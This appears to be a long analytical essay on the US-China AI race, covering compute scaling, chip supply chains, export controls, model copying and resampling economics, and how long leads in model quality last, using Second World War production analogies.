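By the same formula, a developer with seven times a rival's compute and the same methods gets a loss only nine per cent lower. But a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The formula implies that each step cut the loss by about 19 per cent, and users saw a clear leap in ability each time. A sevenfold advantage gives a little under half of such a step.

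Returns may be even lower than the formula implies. DeepMind's later Chinchilla study found that the compute needed for further gains grew faster than a simple power law predicts. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Forethought cites estimates that each year developers used four times as much compute, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these had the same effect as using 12 times the compute each year. At that rate, a sevenfold compute advantage equals about nine months of progress.

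Developers also need compute for research. Before a large training run they test ideas on smaller models, and a company with more chips can run more tests at once. Research speed grows more slowly than compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Compute may matter more as AI systems take over parts of the research.

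In inference, output grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so seven times as many chips can run seven times as many copies of the same model. A developer can also use the extra chips to let each copy work longer on a problem. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose steadily each time the compute per question was multiplied by a fixed amount.

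| Use of compute | How results grow | Effect of seven times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Loss falls as the 0.05 power | Loss about 9 per cent lower |
| Research experiments | Speed rises as roughly the 0.5 power | Research about 2.6 times as fast |
| Inference | In proportion | Seven times as many copies |

The research figure is the least certain of the three because it extends Parrack's estimate beyond the case it was meant for. But these rates help explain how Chinese developers can stay within months of American ones with a fraction of the compute. A shortage of chips reduces the amount of AI a country can run much more than it reduces the quality of its best model.

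### Why mass produces quality in AI

German tank factories had to choose between quality and numbers, but an AI developer can train a better model and then use the same chips to run copies of it. From day to day, the developer still has to divide its chips between training and serving customers. Over a year or two, however, a large stock of chips supports both better models and more copies, and customers' payments help buy more chips.

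A country with few chips therefore cannot concentrate on quality as Germany did, because training an excellent model takes many chips. A country with many chips can match its rival's research and still have most of its chips left. Parrack assumes that the United States has nine units of compute for every one in China. If China used half a unit for research, one American company could match it with another half a unit. That would leave 8.5 American units for running models against half a Chinese unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 14 to one.

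### The supply chain

Making an AI chip involves several countries, and one to three firms dominate most of the steps. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, with a market share that IAPS estimates at 80 to 95 per cent. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia and Google design. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

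A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC and a few other firms then mount the processor and its memory on a single base, a step called packaging. Other companies build the finished units into servers, and data-centre operators provide the buildings, cooling and grid connections.

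Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures them. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC cannot pack transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, as densely as TSMC can. As a result, Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

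Huawei also makes fewer chips, about 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's six million. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about four per cent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached the same ratio in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026.

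Making up for weaker chips takes larger numbers than the square law suggests for weaker weapons. Chips add their calculations together, as in Lanchester's linear law, so it takes seven chips with a seventh of the performance to match one stronger chip. In practice it takes more, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Nvidia links 72 chips so closely that each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei plans to link 8,192, but chips that are further apart will exchange data more slowly.

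A country with slightly worse chips can make up the difference by spending more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the previous generation, Hopper. It estimated that Chinese companies with access to Hopper chips could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones by spending 50 per cent more. The gap was larger for some kinds of inference, where Blackwell chips were up to five times as good.

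Chip manufacturing is now China's bottleneck. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could supply. Huawei's data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, show the same shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units in satellite photographs and estimated from the heat they could remove that the data centres could run 286 megawatts of computing equipment, enough for one of the largest AI sites in China.

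They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimated that about 113,000 Ascend chips were in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 14 times as much compute. China had the land, buildings and power for Horinger, but had to fill it with weaker chips.

American developers would also buy more chips if they could, but they increasingly struggle to connect new data centres to the grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years. The United States does not make enough transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and imports some from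 China.

Local opposition can add to the delays. Residents often object to the water and electricity that a data centre uses, and some local authorities refuse permission. Developers can then look for sites elsewhere.

### How large is the American advantage?

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and industry, says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. He does not cite a measurement, but several published ones come close. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put the United States at about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters up to 2025, gives shares of 77.6 and 10.8 per cent, or 7.2 to one. Parrack puts the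 ratio at nine to one.

Several of these figures rely on the same Epoch AI data, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also measure different things. The cluster data record where chips are, and leave out sites that nobody has reported or located. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* records who owns the chips, and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent by power use, which overstates its share of computing power because its chips do fewer calculations per unit of energy.

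Smuggling makes China's share harder to measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). In January 2026, all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data needed a little over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If that total has since doubled, the smuggled chips would be about seven per cent of it. If the cluster counts had missed all of them, the American advantage would be closer to four to one than seven to one.

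The gap is probably still widening, as Wang believes. Nvidia's annual output is about 25 times Huawei's, while America's existing stock is perhaps seven times China's. Nvidia sells worldwide, but even if only three quarters of its chips went to American data centres, the ratio of new supply would be about 19 to one. China can keep its share from falling only if other Chinese chipmakers, imports and smuggling make up the difference.

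US companies also spend more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that all Chinese cloud companies together would invest about $70 billion in 2025. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion that year.

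The American lead is much smaller in data centres as a whole, most of which were not built for AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and concludes that the United States has a little over twice China's capacity. Earlier estimates of the Chinese total differed by a factor of 15. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports a narrower gap in electricity use, with American data centres using between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much as Chinese ones in 2024.

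### China's lead in electricity

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. Its generating capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, up 10.9 per cent, or about 410 gigawatts, in a year, according to official statistics reported in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). American companies planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, which would be a record, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). More than a quarter of that is battery storage, which does not generate electricity.

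| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI cluster performance, data to 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% | Visuals for Humans |
| AI chips from the leading designer, 2026 | 6 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) | Somala and Bye |
| All data-centre capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 184–231 billion kWh | 140 billion kWh | ARI |
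| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4.4 trillion kWh | 10.6 trillion kWh | Yew and Wen |
| New generating capacity in a year | 86 GW (planned, 2026) | About 410 GW (to October 2026) | EIA, Xinhua |

About three quarters of the new Chinese capacity is wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. Even if the new plants ran at a fifth of their maximum on average, they would supply about 80 gigawatts, roughly eight times what all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data needed in January 2026. China plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030.

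OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its advantage in AI if this "electron gap" persists. The company has a commercial interest in faster permits for power stations, but the delays it complains about are real. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres, predicts that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity.

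Musk's prediction depends on China getting the chips. Cheap and plentiful power lets Chinese companies run inefficient chips that would cost too much to run elsewhere, so electricity can make up for some of the weakness of Huawei's chips, but not for a shortage of them. Chinese data centres used less than two per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, so a larger supply would not have given them much more compute.

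### Steel, oil and chips

The supply of one basic material can be a misleading measure of industrial strength. In 1943 the Soviet Union made about 8.5 million tonnes of steel and Germany about 30 million, yet Soviet factories built more than twice as many tanks and self-propelled guns. Soviet planners put a larger share of their scarce steel into a few standard weapons. Similarly, China's lead in electricity will give it a lead in AI only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

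Oil is the closer comparison for chips, because a rival could cut off the supply. Before the war Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. The American embargo of 1941 left Japan with limited stocks, and within about four months it went to war, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Germany also had few oilfields, and made much of its fuel from coal at great expense.

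Unlike the oil an army burns, chips keep working for years, so a country under a chip embargo can still run the data centres it already has. Those data centres become less important over time, however, because everyone else's stock of chips grows so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a country that had 15 per cent of the total and bought no more chips would have five per cent after one year and less than two per cent after two.

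New chips also replace old ones quickly. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100, its leading chip of 2022, brought in less than a tenth. A Sherman tank from 1942 could still fight in 1945, but a three-year-old chip takes up power and space that a newer one could use to do several times as much work. A stockpile of chips is therefore a poor way to prepare for a long embargo.

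Companies can also use compute without importing the chips. A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, whereas Japan could not have used oil that stayed in California. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, because anyone can run a published Chinese model on American hardware.

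### Export controls as a blockade

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the closest modern equivalent of a wartime blockade. The state of Chinese chipmaking is the strongest evidence that they work. CFR describes SMIC as stuck with 7-nanometre technology, which TSMC put into mass production in 2018. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own version of the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and think Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until then.

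RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress but are not an absolute barrier. According to RAND, they affect a whole industry more than a single training run, so China can produce a few excellent models while remaining short of compute overall. This fits the scaling law, in which a large difference in compute makes a small difference to the loss.

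The size of the gap in compute does not show how much the controls contributed to it. TSMC, Nvidia and ASML were far ahead of their Chinese rivals before 2022, and Chinese companies also have less money to spend. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips and has restricted purchases from Nvidia, so some of the shortage is China's own choice. Without the controls, China would almost certainly have more compute, but it might still have less than the United States.

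The main evidence against the controls is the number of chips that got through. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers that pass through another country appear only in China's figures for this trade. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that can be sold to China legally, but those arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the suspect trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

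Chinese companies also rented chips they could not import, using data centres in other countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, they could even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved to close this gap. It said it wanted to stop companies getting round the limits on shipping chips by using them remotely.

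The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Washington and American AI companies acted in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). China's developers had relied on all three, so the next year will be a much better test of the blockade than the last four.

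A blockade also pushes its target to find substitutes, as Germany did by making fuel from coal. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that scarcity had made Chinese companies more inventive. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model matched GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers with plenty of chips can use efficient methods too, and then train larger models with the compute they save. If scarcity were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips instead of competing for more. This is a convincing argument that developers with more chips will lead, but DeepSeek's result still shows that a follower can reach the previous year's standard cheaply.

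The United States is also vulnerable to a blockade. Its AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so a war there could cut off most of their new supply. According to Girishankar (2026), in *Tech Edge*, China also processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and used its control of them as a weapon in 2025.

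### Which country is in the position of wartime America?

In the popular account of the war, Germany had better tanks but the Allies had more. The United States now has both the best AI models and most of the compute, so it fits neither role. In AI hardware it resembles the America of 1945, which was rich enough to build both the atomic bomb and vast numbers of ordinary weapons. Outside AI hardware, China looks more like wartime America. It makes more steel than the rest of the world combined, generates far more electricity than any other country and can build quickly.

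China's weakness is chips, which it needs to turn this industrial strength into AI. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. He now expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If they got there sooner, China could start using them faster than the United States could, because it already has the power stations.

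## Does near-free copying remove the choice between quality and quantity?

In the war, building better tanks usually meant building fewer. An AI developer doesn't face this choice when copying a model, because a copy of the best model costs almost as little as a copy of the worst. But the developer does face it when running the copies, since better models usually need more computing power for each task. Many attempts by a weak model can sometimes replace one attempt by a strong model, but on some tasks no number of attempts is enough.

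### What a copy costs

Suppose a developer spends F on creating a model and c on chips and power each time the model does a task. Over N tasks, the average cost of a task is:

F/N + c

The formula leaves out the cost of copying because it is so small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 304 billion weights in a 167-gigabyte file, according to the programmer Willison (2026). A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 22 minutes.

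The cost of making each unit, c, was by far the larger part of a tank's average cost, but for an AI model the development cost, F, can be the larger part. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and 14 cents to run for each task, the average cost per task is $1.14 over a billion tasks and 24 cents over ten billion. A developer with many users can therefore afford to develop a much more expensive model than a developer with few.

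Copying also gets improvements into use faster. At their 1944 rate of production, German factories would have needed more than seven months to replace every Panther at the front with a better version, even without losses, and they would have had to retool first. An AI developer can send a new file to all its data centres and switch every user to it within days, although it may roll the file out more slowly to catch faults.

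Most of the delay comes before copying begins. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a new frontier model takes about three months to train and that refining an existing one takes much less time. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres in large numbers, and new chip factories take years to build.

New models can follow one another quickly. In August 2026 Meta released its third model in four months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The models' scores on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 43 in April to 54. Each new model could use chips that had run the previous one.

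Every weapon in the war had to be built separately, but an AI model can be copied almost for free. Attrition also matters less, because an operator can restart a crashed copy from the file, while an army had to replace a burnt-out Panther tank with a new one. But chips still have to be built separately, and a bomb or power cut that shuts down a data centre stops every copy running there.

### How many copies the chips can run

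AI models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The number of copies that can work at once equals the number of tokens the chips produce per second divided by the number each copy needs per second.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its own service, which ran on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A machine with eight of these chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user received about 21 a second. One machine could therefore generate about 700 answers at once, or 88 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips could generate 8.8 million answers at once. The true total would be lower, because some of the chips would have to process users' requests, which DeepSeek did on separate machines.

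A chip can do so many jobs because it reads the model's weights from memory once and applies them to many conversations together. A "copy" in this sense is a separate job, and hundreds of jobs can share one set of weights. But even the first job needs at least three H100 chips, because the DeepSeek file is 167 gigabytes and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

Running each copy faster reduces the number of copies the same chips can run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 writes 119 tokens a second, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. If every job on the 100,000 chips had to run at that speed, and the chips' total output stayed the same, they could handle about 1.6 million jobs instead of 8.8 million. In practice the number would fall further, because chips work less efficiently when fewer jobs share each reading of the model's weights.

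Better models can also reduce the number of copies. If a new model needs five times as much calculation for each token, the same chips can run only a fifth as many copies at the old speed. The operator can replace every copy of the old model within days, but it needs more chips to keep the same number running at that speed.

### One expensive run or fifty cheap ones

Running costs differ widely among Meta's newest models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, with the much more expensive Muse Wonder and with small models from other companies. Its scores come from a newer version of the index than the one used for Muse Spark, so they cannot be compared with Muse Spark's.

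| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 28 | $0.58 |

One task on Muse Wonder costs a Meta customer as much as about 50 on Muse Ember. By this measure, the customer gives up far more quantity for quality than Germany did when it built a Tiger instead of a Panzer IV. However, a company can sell one model below cost and another at a large profit, so the ratio between the numbers of chips the two models occupy may be much higher or lower than 50 to one.

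For some work, the cheap model does as well as more expensive ones. Muse Ember scored 68.1 per cent on AutomationBench-AA, a test of how well models work as agents, using other programs to carry out a job in many steps. Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did no better. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Ember as a model for the work that agents repeat all day, such as small coding jobs and pulling information out of long documents.

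Customers can also send nine tasks in ten to Ember and the hardest one to Wonder. The average cost is then 82 cents a task, about an eighth of the price of using Wonder for everything. They can change the proportions from minute to minute, provided they can tell which tasks are hard.

The cheap model can also try the same task many times. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

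1 − (1−p)^n

Fifty attempts, each with a five per cent chance of success, give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. The table shows how that figure changes with the chance per attempt.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price ratio of 50 to one, a much weaker model can match the expensive one for the same money. It needs only a 4.5 per cent chance of success per attempt to match a model that succeeds nine times in ten, and 1.4 per cent to match one that succeeds half the time. When the chances are small, a model a tenth as likely to succeed needs about ten times as many attempts. Numbers therefore make up for quality at the rate of Lanchester's linear law, not the more favourable rate of his square law.

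Experiments confirm that the method can work. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. With 100 attempts at each problem, the model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9 per cent of them, and with 10,000, to 98.4 per cent. In some tasks, many attempts by a weaker model beat a single attempt by a stronger one and cost less.

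### Why extra attempts often fail

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model break that assumption, because they share the same weights and tend to fail on the same problems. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes by giving GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, 500 real software faults to repair.

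With one attempt at each fault, the model fixed 67.0 per cent of them. Eight attempts produced a working repair for 79.0 per cent, and 16 attempts for 79.2 per cent. If every attempt at every fault had an independent 67 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would fix more than 99.9 per cent. Extra attempts helped little because the 67 per cent average combined many faults that the model nearly always fixed with others that it almost never fixed.

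Averages can therefore make mass look more useful than it is. It is better to calculate the result for each task from that task's own chance of success, then average the results. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the remaining tasks blind spots. Only changing how answers are found, for example by adding a different model, can remove them. The Manhattan Project similarly used several different methods to separate uranium.

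If a fact is not in a model's weights, asking the model 50 times will not produce it, except by a lucky guess, although an agent may be able to look it up. Muse Ember answered only 21.1 per cent of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 50.5 per cent correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. Ember declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions.

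Even when one of the attempts is right, somebody has to find it. A program can check a mathematical proof or test whether software runs, but it can't reliably check a military plan or a company's strategy, so a general given 50 plans has to read all 50. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found that common ways of choosing an answer without an automatic check, such as taking the most frequent one, stopped improving after about 100 attempts, even though the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing.

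Other AI systems can do some of the choosing. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used AI critics to reject bad repairs and then compared the surviving ones in pairs. This method picked a working repair for 76.4 per cent of the faults, close to the 79.0 per cent possible with a perfect judge. A version with three votes on each pair gave nearly the same result, but the whole process cost $1.10 per fault. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger Anthropic model, reached 76.4 per cent for a reported $1.05. The two costs come from different set-ups, but they suggest that paying for extra attempts and checks can use up the savings from a cheap model.

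Mistakes in checking set a limit that no budget can raise. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the check accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is:

p / (p + (1−p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so extra attempts do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If the cheap model succeeds five per cent of the time (p) and the check passes five per cent of wrong answers (f), fifty attempts will almost certainly produce an answer that passes, but that answer has only a 51 per cent chance of being right. A stronger model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time is more reliable on its first attempt, without any checking. Cutting f to one per cent raises the cheap model's figure to 84 per cent, so a better check can help more than any number of extra runs.

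Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in two sets of programming exercises whose tests missed some faults. Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the tests but were wrong. When such errors were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They concluded that no amount of resampling would make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. This conclusion depends on the tests being imperfect, so it applies much less to formal mathematics, where a proof checker accepts almost no invalid proofs.

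### Thresholds

Long tasks can turn small differences in quality into large differences in success rate. Suppose a job has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the job less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent, it will complete the job 3.4 per cent of the time. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete it 72 per cent of the time, even though it is only about a quarter more likely than the first model to get any single step right.

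The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. If its true chance of success was 30 per cent on each attempt, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, so extra runs would be well worth paying for.

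The institute's hardest test network, Zero Energy, produced a sharper divide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through, while two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

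| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute built the network to follow many good security practices and did not plant a way in. No person helped the models, but the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyber attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not show how the public version would perform against a company defending itself.

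Sol's failures do not prove that its chance of success was zero. A model with a five per cent chance per attempt would fail 12 times in a row slightly more than half the time. With that chance, Sol would have needed about 90 attempts to have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If Sol's chance was zero, no budget would have been enough. A buyer can't tell from a short series of failures which is true, and may spend a lot of money finding out.

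The newer model was also cheaper to use. A median run of GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much as one of GPT-6.2 Astra. A better model can finish a job with less work, leaving the chips free for another job.

Other tests show steady gains instead of thresholds. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On hard challenges, Sol succeeded 17 per cent of the time and Astra 39 per cent. If each attempt by Sol had an independent 17 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be slightly higher than Astra's chance in one. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Depending on the difficulty of the task, the two models can therefore perform equally, Sol can match one attempt by Astra with about three of its own, or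 extra attempts may never close the gap.

A developer can sometimes lower a threshold by checking the work after each step. If the model that is right 80 per cent of the time can detect a failed step and try each step up to three times, it gets 99.2 per cent of steps right. This raises its chance of finishing all 32 steps from less than 0.1 per cent to 77 per cent. Repeating single steps takes far less computation than repeating the whole job.

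Using many copies of a weaker model in place of a better one works only where a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A programmer can run a faulty program on a test machine as often as necessary. But an attacker on a defended network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, and the defenders can then close the route before the second attempt. In that case, a model that succeeds the first time has an advantage that a hundred weaker copies can't match.

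### Large teams of agents

Copying also lets a developer put many copies of its best model to work at once, without recruiting or training anyone. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a team of copies to search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief and a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it. The agents also opened new tasks as they went.

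The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions. The agents found about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One report described a previously unknown enzyme system. An agent had noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature.

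Fewer agents were probably working at any one moment than the number 949 suggests. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, or about 2,800 a second. If all of these were output, 23 copies writing continuously at the speed of Muse Spark 1.1 could have produced them. More agents than that may have been open at once, since agents spend time waiting for other programs, but the search was still a large amount of work done by a modest number of copies.

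Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that its scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that this account is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considers the finding essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

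The search suited a large team because agents could examine different enzymes at the same time, and a second look could rule out many weak candidates. Having one agent review another's work gave limited protection because both ran the same model and could share its blind spots. The independent check came from Anthropic's scientists, who confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

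More agents would not have made those experiments much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1−s)/n)

If a tenth of a project is laboratory work that has to happen in sequence, 950 agents can finish the project 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and even a million agents can't finish it ten times as fast. A better model could still shorten the project by choosing experiments that need fewer rounds of laboratory work.

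## How long does a lead in model quality last?

A better model can do jobs that no number of copies of a weaker model can do, but its advantage ends when a rival has an equally good one. In the war, a better tank gave an army an edge for a year or two. Most broad tests in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The American lead is short because rivals learn a great deal from each other, and it has lasted largely because Chinese developers have too few chips to make full use of what they learn.

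### Measuring the gap

Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency in November 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Published measurements are similar. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so success on a hard test counts for more. By this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

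The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, uses a similar method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software, cyber security and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) calculates the chance p that a model solves a task as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

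Eight months made a large difference to what the models could do. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model was only two months behind. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it is not neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used unpublished questions.

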